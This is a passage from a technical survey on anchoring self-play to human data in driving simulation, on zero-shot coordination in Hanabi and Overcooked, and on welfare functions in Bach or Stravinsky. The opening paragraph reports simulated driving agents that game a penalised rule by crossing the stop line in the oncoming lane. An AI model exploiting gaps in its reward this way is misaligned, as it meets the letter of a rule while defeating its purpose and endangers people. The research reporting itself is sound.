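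Some agents also got around a rule even though the reward included it. They lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane, so they drove past it in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues used networks a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and much less simulated experience, so larger networks and more experience might fix some of these failures. But they have not found a general way to calculate whether a driver has given way, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

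### From 30 minutes of data to a large anchor and back

In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes. They then trained agents through self-play, penalising them for departing from the imitation model. In tests on 10,000 new scenes, an agent controlled one randomly chosen car while the other cars replayed their recorded movements. The penalty reduced the agent's collision rate from 27.3 to 14.7 per cent and raised the share of drives that reached their goal from 67 to 76 per cent, but it also raised the share that left the road from 7.0 to 9.3 per cent. The imitation model on its own collided about as often as the agent trained with the penalty but reached its goal in only 44 per cent of drives.

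These collision rates are far too high for a real car. One likely reason is that the simulator ran at about 2,000 steps a second, which limited training to 200 scenes.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger anchor, an imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset of about 500,000 scenes. The anchor sees every road user in the scene, while each self-play agent sees only its own surroundings. The agents also earn a reward for actions to which the anchor assigns a high probability. Chang and colleagues measured realism with Waymo's benchmark for simulated drivers, which compares speeds, distances between vehicles and positions on the road with human recordings. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, their version of the 2024 method 0.716, SPACeR 0.741 and the anchor 0.766. SPACeR's policy is about one-fiftieth the size of the anchor.

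The KL penalty accounted for most of the gain. Rewarding likely actions without the penalty made the agents less varied and hardly more realistic. The anchor's quality mattered less than one might expect, since an anchor that scored only 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732. With the penalty in place, Chang and colleagues could remove the reward for reaching a goal without making the agents less realistic.

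That left open how much human data an anchor needs. In SPACeR's main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists also followed recorded paths during training, so human data entered in two ways. Cornelisse and colleagues removed this second source and returned to a small clone. They call their method *spiced self-play*:

1. Take a small set of recorded scenes. Two hundred of them make 30 minutes. In each, infer the actions of the car that carried the recording equipment, which an expert was driving by hand.
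2. Train a network to predict those actions from the car's surroundings, then freeze it. This clone is the anchor.
3. Place up to 32 road users in a simulated scene and control them all with one new policy, which starts out acting at random. Each receives 1 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. In every situation that the agents reach, penalise the policy for departing from the clone, with λ at 0.075.

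Training lasts for 20 billion steps, which is about 63 years of driving and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

### The two directions of the KL penalty

The KL divergence between two policies depends on which comes first. Write τ for the clone and π for the agent's policy, as in the previous section. The penalty in Diplomacy was KL(π ‖ τ), which weights each action by how often the agent takes it. SPACeR uses this direction too. Spiced self-play and the 2024 method use the reverse,

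KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(*a*) log[τ(*a*)/π(*a*)],

which weights each action by how often the clone takes it.

Suppose the clone gives way at a junction 90 per cent of the time and goes first otherwise. An agent that always gives way has a divergence of 0.105 in the Diplomacy direction, but an infinite divergence in the spiced direction, because it never goes first and the clone sometimes does. If instead the clone never crosses the centre line to avoid an obstacle and the agent does so 10 per cent of the time, the divergence is infinite in the Diplomacy direction and 0.105 in the spiced direction. Real networks give every action some probability, so in practice the infinite divergences would be large but finite.

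The second case matters most when data are scarce. Thirty minutes of driving contain few emergencies, and an agent should be free to make a sensible manoeuvre even if the recorded drivers never needed it.

The reverse direction also changes how reward competes with habit. For a single decision, the same reasoning as for piKL shows that *Q*(*a*) + λτ(*a*)/π(*a*) must equal the same number μ for every action that the clone takes. Therefore

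π(*a*) = λτ(*a*) / (μ − *Q*(*a*)),

where μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In Diplomacy the corresponding formula was exponential. If going first at the junction is worth 0.75 more than giving way and λ is 0.075, an agent with the Diplomacy penalty gives way 0.04 per cent of the time, and one with the spiced penalty still does so 9 per cent of the time. Human habits survive better, but so do the clone's mistakes. If the clone makes an error 1 per cent of the time and the error costs a full point, the spiced agent still makes it about 0.07 per cent of the time, while the other almost never does.

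The direction of the penalty has less effect on which convention wins. In the previous section's north–south game with the 70/30 anchor, the southern convention disappears when λ reaches about 0.27, or about 0.21 if the penalty is reversed. With an anchor that goes north 99 per cent of the time, the threshold is between 0.12 and 0.13 in both directions. The driving experiments don't show which direction works better, because SPACeR also had a much stronger anchor than the methods that use the reverse direction.

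### How the results change with more data

Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policies in 10,000 new scenes, in which one agent drove and everyone else replayed recorded movements. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the agent was moving towards it. The comparison system, SMART, learns by imitation. The figures are percentages, and the last column gives collisions when one policy controls everyone:

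| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-play only) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 30 minutes, imitation only | 12.5 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 9.5 |
| 52 days, imitation only | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

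With 30 minutes of human data, the rate of at-fault collisions was a third of the rate without human data, and less than half the rate for imitation trained on 52 days of data. The margins of error on the anchored policies' at-fault rates are 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, so the differences between 30 minutes, three hours and 30 hours could be due to chance. The figures are for the best policy trained on each amount of data, and other runs may have done worse.

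Ten minutes of human data was too little. The at-fault rate fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent, and the share of drives completed without a collision or leaving the road fell from 96.7 to 94.1 per cent. Other cars hit this agent, through no fault of its own, in 2.5 per cent of scenes (the third column minus the second), compared with 0.6 per cent for the agent without human data. Anchored agents drive more slowly, and a replayed car does not brake for a slower car in front, so some of these collisions might not happen in real traffic. But the at-fault measure leaves them all out, which favours an agent that others run into.

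Every anchored policy left the road about twice as often as ordinary self-play did. Noise in the data may explain part of this, because the recorded human drives cross the road's edge in 1.2 per cent of scenes when the simulator reproduces them with the same set of actions. Anchoring raised the score on Waymo's realism benchmark from 0.680 to 0.725. More data did not raise it further, and imitation scored 0.755.

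The 30-minute clone completed 37 per cent of drives cleanly alongside replayed traffic, and the policy anchored to it completed 97 per cent. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that penalties for departing from a human clone tie self-play to recorded behaviour when it could explore freely beyond it. The result partly answers this objection, because it shows that agents can depart from the clone where the reward is strong enough. The penalty still discourages strategies better than human ones.

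The "30 minutes" does not include all the human data used. The simulated scenes also take their maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recordings. Since the recorded cars usually began and ended on the correct side of the road, these positions already show where people drive. Such data are easier to collect than full recordings, but they matter a great deal. With the same 30-minute clone and only ten scenes for self-play, the at-fault rate was 14 per cent.

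### Human conventions or just caution

Anchoring also made crashes less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the change in speed that each at-fault collision would cause, a common predictor of injury. The average change fell only from 2.1 to 1.8 metres per second, but the largest fell from 14.8 to 7.4. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change exceeds 15 miles per hour. The share of collisions with a change above that level fell from 23.3 per cent without human data to 2.0 per cent, or about one crash, with it.

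The anchored agents took 6.4 seconds on average to complete a drive, compared with 3.8 seconds for the others. In videos, they left larger gaps, cut in less and gave way more at junctions. Their average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and their sideways distance from the recorded path fell from 2.4 to 1.3 metres.

The agent could have produced many of these results by learning to slow down rather than by learning human conventions. A slower car has more time to react and hits things less hard, whatever other drivers expect. The smaller sideways distance is better evidence of human-like paths, though Cornelisse and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to agents swerving around replayed cars.

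The test with IDM traffic helps separate the two explanations, because IDM cars react to the car ahead but have no human habits about who goes first. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, 30 minutes or more of human data reduced the rate of at-fault collisions with IDM cars from 3.8 per cent to between 2.2 and 3.6. With human replays, the rate fell from 4.9 per cent to between 2.1 and 2.8. The improvement with IDM cars suggests the agents became more careful in general, and the larger improvement with replays suggests they also learned something specific to people, though the margins of about 0.4 points make the difference uncertain. A cleaner test would compare the anchored agents with self-play agents that have no human data but are rewarded for driving at the same speed.

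The results in the hard scenes also weaken the claim that these policies outperform imitation. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their policies keep the same advantage there, but the imitation model trained on 52 days of data had an at-fault rate of 2.7 per cent, about the same as theirs. The imitation model did worse in ordinary scenes and when it controlled every car.

### Partners that react

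Agents can also train directly with replayed traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues found that such agents caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of test scenes with replayed traffic, fewer than any spiced policy. But when these agents drove among copies of themselves, the rate rose to 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. An agent that trains only with replayed cars never meets a driver who responds to it, and it can learn to rely on those cars to follow their recorded paths whatever it does.

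The advantage of self-play may depend on what it replaces. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car among simulated traffic with self-play, in which the same policy also controlled up to ten other vehicles. Self-play had no consistent advantage across six tests.

Replays are also a limited substitute for people in testing. A real person might let a pushy driver in, wave a hesitant one through or lose patience with them, but a recorded driver can't react. At a junction where each driver would normally wait to see what the other does, the recorded car goes or waits as it did originally, whatever the other car does.

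The experiments with the 2024 method, SPACeR, and spiced self-play all took place in simulation without live drivers, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results would carry over to the road. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned by self-play can transfer to real-world sensor data after the perception system is lightly adapted. This result does not address how people respond to the agent.

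Tools already exist for a test with people. *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) describes a simulator in which people drive alongside a motion planner in real time, and its experiments check that the simulator keeps participants synchronised and can handle many agents. Researchers could use it to pair people with anchored and unanchored policies, without telling them which kind they had, and measure how often each pair crashed, got stuck or misread who was going first.

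## Hanabi and Overcooked: coordinating with strangers without human data

Researchers have tested agents with live partners in Hanabi and Overcooked, unlike in the driving experiments. Both are common-payoff games, so no player gains by misleading a partner, and when capable players do badly together, they have usually failed to coordinate. Many of the agents learned without recordings of people. Their designers tried to keep them from forming conventions that a stranger would not share, instead of teaching them the stranger's conventions.

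Hanabi is a card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5, and the team has to build a stack in each colour from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit. The score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25, but it usually drops to zero if the team loses all its lives.

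In Overcooked, two cooks in a small kitchen put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and deliver the soup for a reward. The cooks can see everything, so the difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the game as a test of coordination. It found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but far worse when paired with a model of a human player.

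### Why self-play produces private codes

A hint can convey more than its literal content, because the player could have given a different one. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. With this code, one hint gives a complete instruction, whereas telling a partner that a card is a red 2 takes two, so self-play rewards using the code. But if each of the five colours stands for a different card in a five-card hand, there are 120 such codes, all equally good, and two training runs are unlikely to find the same one.

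Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with SAD, a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with the other agents in the group. In one of these new pairs, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

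*Zero-shot coordination* aims to avoid such failures. Designers agree on a learning method but not on a policy, and each trains an agent separately. The agents must then play well together the first time they meet. In the related problem of *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent may be paired with any partner, including one that did not learn by the same method. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes zero-shot coordination as a step towards coordinating with people, because it should reveal general principles of coordination.

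### Other-play and the lever game

Hu and colleagues explain their method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Both receive the lever's payoff if they choose the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine levers have a payoff of 1 and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to choose a lever worth 1, but those nine are interchangeable, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine and average 0.11.

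*Other-play* trains the agent with a copy of itself whose labels are shuffled. The shuffle can exchange any of the nine levers that pay 1, but it has to leave the 0.9 lever alone, because no other lever has that payoff. If the agent chooses the 0.9 lever with probability *q*, its average reward is

0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9.

The first term covers the case where both copies choose the 0.9 lever, and the second covers the case where both choose among the other nine, where the shuffle leaves them a one-in-nine chance of matching. Always choosing the 0.9 lever earns 0.9, never choosing it earns 0.11, and no mixture of the two earns more than 0.9. The agent therefore accepts a tenth less than the best payoff to make a choice that a stranger can reproduce.

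Agents still have to learn this policy. The average reward rises with *q* only when *q* is above about 0.11, so an agent that starts by choosing evenly among the levers, with *q* at 0.1, is just inside the wrong basin of attraction. Hu and colleagues' agents still learned to choose the 0.9 lever, both with their training partners and with new ones.

The general method uses the game's *symmetries*, which are relabellings of its situations, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Write Φ for the set of symmetries and *J*(π¹, π²) for the expected reward when the players follow policies π¹ and π². Self-play maximises *J*(π¹, π²), whereas other-play maximises

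E *J*(π¹, φ(π²)), with φ drawn evenly from Φ.

Here φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling. Relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their score, so shuffling one player's labels has the same effect as shuffling each player's separately. The objective is therefore the average score when agents from two designers play together after breaking the symmetries independently. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better with a different learning method.

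In Hanabi, other-play gives each player a different one of the 120 possible shuffles of the colours during training, so agents can't rely on a convention such as "blue means play your first card". This raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left its self-play score at about 24. For SAD agents that also had to predict whether their cards were playable, other-play raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07.

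Agents can still develop some private codes when the colours are shuffled. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are arranged. Codes based on ranks also still work, because the stacks run from 1 to 5 and the ranks therefore cannot be shuffled.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a SAD agent. Counting the points from games that ended early, people averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the SAD agent. They lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the SAD agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The SAD agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random numbers, so playing well with very similar agents did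 not make it a good partner for people.

The designers must also know the symmetries in advance and agree on them. If one designer's list includes the exchange of colours and another's doesn't, the second designer's agent may form a colour code that the first's cannot read. But the designers don't need identical software. Wolski and colleagues trained 22 versions of other-play, with different network designs and training settings, for Yokai, another cooperative game. Eleven versions played well enough to keep, and these scored 4.89 in cross-play within a version and 4.85 between versions.

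### Off-belief learning

*Off-belief learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents private codes and does not need a list of symmetries. It starts from the difference between what the rules guarantee and what a player infers from a partner's choice. If a partner points to a card and says "green", the card is green whatever the partner's reasons. A player can infer that the card is also playable only by assuming something about how the partner chooses hints.

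The agent interprets past actions as if a fixed reference policy, π₀, had chosen them, but assumes that all players will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. The value of an action is its expected reward plus the value of continuing with π₁, averaged over the possible hidden cards and weighted by how likely they would be if π₀ had produced the game so far. If π₀ chooses at random, its choices contain no information about the cards, so the agent can rely only on the literal content of hints.

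Each training step has three parts:

1. A network trained on games played by π₀ draws a possible hand for the agent, given everything it has observed.
2. The simulator puts this hand in place of the real one and plays out the agent's action and the partner's reply.
3. The agent learns from the simulated reward.

Suppose the partner starts using "blue" to mean "play your first card". The simulated first card is no more likely to be playable after that hint, so the agent gains nothing by following it, and the convention can't form.

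Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game for a reward of 1 point. Agents trained by self-play use the lamp, but half of them use it the opposite way, so pairs from different runs gain 10 or lose 10 about equally often. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the lamp as random, so Alice removes the barrier and earns 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

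All training runs should arrive at the same policy, because π₀ fixes how the agent interprets the past. On the last turn, that interpretation determines the value of each action, and the method converts those values into probabilities with a formula that treats ties the same way in every run. The policy for the last turn then determines the action values on the turn before, and so on back to the start.

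The argument requires players to take turns. Designers can convert a simultaneous game by putting the players in order and hiding the first player's choice from the second, but the unique result may be poor. In the lever game, the second player assumes that the first chose at random among the ten levers, so each 1-point lever has an expected score of 0.1 and the 0.9-point lever has 0.09. The second player then picks at random among the nine 1-point levers, the first does the same, and they average 0.11 points, about an eighth of what other-play scores.

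In Hanabi, playing without conventions costs about three points out of 25. The reference policy need not be random, however. Once the agent has learned this first level, its policy can serve as the reference for a second level, and so on. A first-level player tends to share useful facts, so a second-level player infers that a hinted card is probably worth playing. Conventions return, but separate runs derive nearly the same ones. These are average scores from Hu and colleagues, including games with a clone of human players:

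| Method | With training partner | With other runs | With clone of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

By the fourth level, the agent had recovered nearly all of the loss. Even the first-level agent did much better with the clone than other-play did, despite its lower self-play score.

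### Training with many different partners

An agent can also prepare for strangers by practising with many kinds of partner. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call their version of this *fictitious co-play* in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 self-play agents for Overcooked that differed only in their random seeds. They saved a copy of each agent before training, at half its final reward and at the end of training, which gave 96 fixed partners. Then they trained a new agent to play well with all of them. The partners follow different conventions because they come from separate training runs, and they differ in skill because they were saved at different stages.

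The agent needed to train with partners from early stages of training as well as fully trained ones. An agent that has met only experts has never had to work around a partner who stands still. When the pool contained only fully trained partners, the number of deliveries the agent and its partner made per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a clone of human players, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with partners that acted at random.

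Strouse and colleagues tested this with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with any of the other agents, and participants preferred it as a partner. One of the other agents had trained with a clone of human players, but the clone had learned from only half of 25 recorded games. The trial therefore shows only that variety in training partners can beat a small amount of human data.

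The method fails when the pool contains too few kinds of partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup. Every self-play agent learns to make onion soup, so even a larger pool of them contains none that make tomato soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the trained agent spoils the person's plan. The remedy is to include partners with different preferences, even ones that earn less reward.

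Fictitious co-play struggles in Hanabi because there are so many possible codes. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained a fictitious co-play agent with 144 partners from 36 runs, and it averaged only 14.0 points with human-like players. Even if each run had found a different one of the 120 colour codes described above, the pool would have covered only 30 per cent of them. Strouse and colleagues had warned that complex games might need an unrealistically large pool.

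Later methods are designed to produce more useful variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, which trains each new partner to score badly with the earlier ones, pushing it towards a different convention. A partner could also score badly by recognising strangers and sabotaging them, so CoMeDi includes practice games that discourage this. In the Overcooked trial, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. CoMeDi was the only agent to exceed that average, though the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). People followed several conventions, and the one found by ordinary self-play suited only half of the situations in which the conventions differed.

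*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model to generate new partners. The model learns from simulated players first and can then adjust to a small amount of human play. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that adding partners often isn't enough. They train agents in virtual versions of a game that block some situations, which exposes the agents to a wide range of imperfect partners. They report strong results with people.

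Trials with people have also become more careful. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play with six kinds of agent, and drew each agent at random from eight training runs so that the comparison would not depend on one unusually good run. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested 30 people and included teams of two people and one agent, in which the people can form a convention that the agent has to adopt.

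### Working out a partner's convention during play

A varied pool of partners is most useful if the agent can tell which kind it has. The partners in fictitious co-play never change, so the agent has to adapt to them, using a network that remembers earlier moves. Suppose cooks can walk clockwise or anticlockwise around a counter, both habits are equally common, and each cook follows their habit 90 per cent of the time. After one clockwise step by its partner, the agent should be 90 per cent sure that the partner's habit is clockwise, and after two, nearly 99 per cent.

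*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes this inference explicit. The method sorts training partners into groups by behaviour and trains a best response to each group. During play, the agent estimates which group its partner resembles and switches to the matching response. This improved coordination in Overcooked. However, if the descriptions of behaviour are too coarse, the agent may treat two different strategies as one.

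A wrong guess in Overcooked usually wastes a few seconds, but a misread hint in Hanabi can lose the team a life. A Hanabi game also lasts about 65 turns, so a player may have few chances to see a rare convention before it matters.

People also build new conventions as they play. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that pairs of people in Overcooked improved from game to game as they developed shared strategies, while pairs of one person and one agent stayed at about the same level. Hu and colleagues (2021) note as a limitation that off-belief learning cannot introduce conventions within a game.

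A simpler solution is to tell people how the agent plays. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used written instructions to steer Hanabi agents towards one of two strategies that people commonly use. When people knew the instructions, they coordinated much better with the agents.

### How human data compares

The most direct alternative is to learn from people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online platform. The team first used piKL, the anchored search from Diplomacy, to turn a model trained to imitate these players into models of people at several skill levels. They then trained a best response to those models, with a penalty for actions that people rarely take. During play, a further search corrects serious mistakes.

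In their first trial, 56 people of all skill levels each played one game with this agent, one with a plain best response to the clone, and one with a human expert they had never met. They averaged 17.2 with the agent, 16.7 with the best response and 14.5 with the expert. If the scores are treated as independent, the agent's lead over the experts is about 1.4 times its standard error, which is weak evidence that it was the better partner. Expert participants averaged 23.1 with other experts and 19.3 with the agent, which fits the idea that experts share conventions with each other that they don't share with beginners.

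In a second trial, experts played repeatedly with both agents. With the search-based agent they averaged 22.2 points and reached a perfect 25 in 32 per cent of games, compared with 21.2 points and 23 per cent with the plain best response. Both differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Such trials are expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues built artificial test partners. They trained clones on 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, a site whose players teach one another a published set of conventions. They then improved the clones by self-play with a KL penalty for leaving human play. The resulting partners average 22.8 points together. Other researchers may use 1,858 of the two-player games for training and can play 1,000 games with the hidden partners. These are the first results:

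| Method | Human play used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 games | 19.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 |
| Other-play | None | 13.9 |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | 1,858 games | 12.8 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.2 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 games | 2.1 |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.6 |

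The best method without human data outperformed those that used a small human dataset, but a fairly simple use of the full dataset did better still, although that agent had the advantage of learning from the same games as its test partners. Other-play's median score was 19, far above its average, so it often coordinated well and often failed completely. The ranking might change with human partners, who could adapt to an agent in ways that the artificial partners don't.

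### When people have conventions of their own

Off-belief learning does well with human-like partners, although people use some conventions that reasoning from the rules would never produce. Two studies from 2026 help to explain this by measuring how much players infer beyond the literal content of hints. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculates the chance that each card played in Hanabi will fail, given only the hints and visible cards. The *convention gap* is the average of these chances minus the actual failure rate. It can also come from a partner who tends to hint playable cards, so it does not measure agreed conventions alone.

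For pairs of people from hanab.live, the literal chance of failure averaged 31.4 per cent, but only 5.3 per cent of plays failed, a gap of 26 percentage points. For off-belief learning, the gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. The fifth-level gap is similar to the human one, but the agents and the people may use different conventions.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) therefore compared the gap in each type of situation and found that the agents and the people are alike in the common ones. At the fifth level, the agents mostly follow one rule, that a card hinted by colour is playable, and people gain about as much from such hints. An agent can arrive at this rule by assuming that its partner is helpful, which probably explains much of the success of off-belief learning with human-like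 partners.

The largest difference is in hints about one card that are meant to make the partner play another. In a convention called the *finesse*, the card to be played is in an agreed position and no hint has touched it. When people played an untouched card just after a colour hint to a different card, the chance of failure based on the literal content of the hints was 69.6 per cent, but only 5.7 per cent of the plays failed. No level of off-belief learning learned to use this convention. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that it may be impossible to express in a hierarchy that starts from a fixed reference policy. Plays that follow a hint to another card make up about 4 per cent of human plays, so an agent can score well without the convention.

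An agent also can't stop its partner from reading conventions into what it does. Fukushima and colleagues examined 2,040 older games that people had played with three hand-written agents. Two of the agents chose hints to prompt a particular action, while the third, Outer, gave informative hints without that aim. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that had a 38 to 41 per cent chance of failing, judged by the hints' literal meaning. But 34 per cent of their plays failed with Outer, compared with 14 and 18 per cent with the others. Cards that no hint had touched failed 84 per cent of the time when people played them, more than the 72 per cent expected from the hints' literal meaning. Many people were probably acting on messages that the agents had not sent.

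Avoiding arbitrary conventions is therefore a good default when an agent meets a stranger whose habits it doesn't know. It works better in Hanabi than one might expect, but it can't be enough in general. In the driving game, swapping left and right is a symmetry, so other-play gives every policy the same score of ½ and can't favor either side. An agent could learn which side to drive on from one look at the traffic. Labels can help in some games. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), for example, a language model matched signals to levers by their order in the prompt. But the rules of zero-shot coordination don't allow agents to use labels.

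How much human data an agent needs depends on how many arbitrary choices its partners have made. In Hanabi, 1,858 games were too few for the methods that Dizdarević and colleagues tried. None of those methods started with an off-belief learning agent and used the games only to teach it what it lacked. Written conventions may be easier to obtain than recorded games. When they gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 a description of the hanab.live conventions, its average score rose from 5.4 to 9.9. Language models have improved greatly since that 2025 test, so the gain from the description is more informative than either score.

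## Bach or Stravinsky: when agents prefer different conventions

Partners in Hanabi and Overcooked share a reward, so they never have a reason to prefer different conventions. In many other situations they do. The standard example is *Bach or Stravinsky*, which older papers call Battle of the Sexes. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky:

| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
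|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to pick Bach, or for both to pick Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each player picks their own favourite with probability 3/5. They then make the same choice only 48 per cent of the time and average 1.2 each, which is less than the 2 a player gets when both pick the other player's favourite.

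Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call a game a *bargaining problem* if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players disagree about which is best. This one has an obvious compromise, because the players' positions are mirror images. As with the dropped phone call, they can toss a coin, which gives each an average of 2.5. The compromise is less obvious when the positions differ:

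| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

### Welfare functions that disagree

A *welfare function* scores outcomes by combining all the players' payoffs, so an engineer can use one to choose among equilibria. Three common ones add the payoffs, take the smaller one, or multiply them. In the second game, each favours a different outcome:

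| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both pick Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin between them | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

A fair coin maximizes the product of the two players' average payoffs. If a coin picks Bach with probability *p*, those payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*. Their product is 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which is highest when *p* is ½.

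All three functions are *impartial*, meaning that the score stays the same if the players swap payoffs. Impartiality rules out some equilibria, such as one with payoffs of (1, 11) when the alternative is (15, 10). Swapping the players turns (1, 11) into (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10), so no reasonable impartial function would select (1, 11). But impartiality doesn't determine the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

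The disagreement partly depends on how one player's payoffs compare with the other's. If player 2's payoffs were in units half as large, the same game would read (4, 2) and (2, 4). The sum would then be 6 for both outcomes, and the minimum would favour the fair coin. The product favours the fair coin in either set of units. Game theorists who doubt that anyone can compare two people's payoffs tend to prefer the product for this reason, while others accept such comparisons and prefer the sum. Training agents to maximise their total reward, as in Phi-Actor-Critic, already treats their payoffs as comparable.

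Suppose two companies train agents separately, one to maximise the sum of the players' payoffs and the other to maximise the minimum. Each agent cooperates perfectly with copies of itself, but when the two agents meet, one picks Bach, the other picks Stravinsky, and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. Both companies could defend their choice of welfare function, and neither has been greedy or careless.

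### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Stastny and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice using two algorithms designed to produce cooperation. The first is *LOLA* (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA learner takes into account that its partner is also learning, whereas an ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed during each update. LOLA is a form of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent tries to influence what its partner learns.

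Write *V*₁ and *V*₂ for the players' long-run rewards and θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define their policies. Player 1 updates its policy by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂,

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, δ is the size of the step, and η is the assumed size of the partner's next step. The term δ∇₁*V*₁ is the ordinary policy gradient. In the last term, ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how a change in player 1's policy would change what player 2 learns, and ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much player 1 would gain from that.

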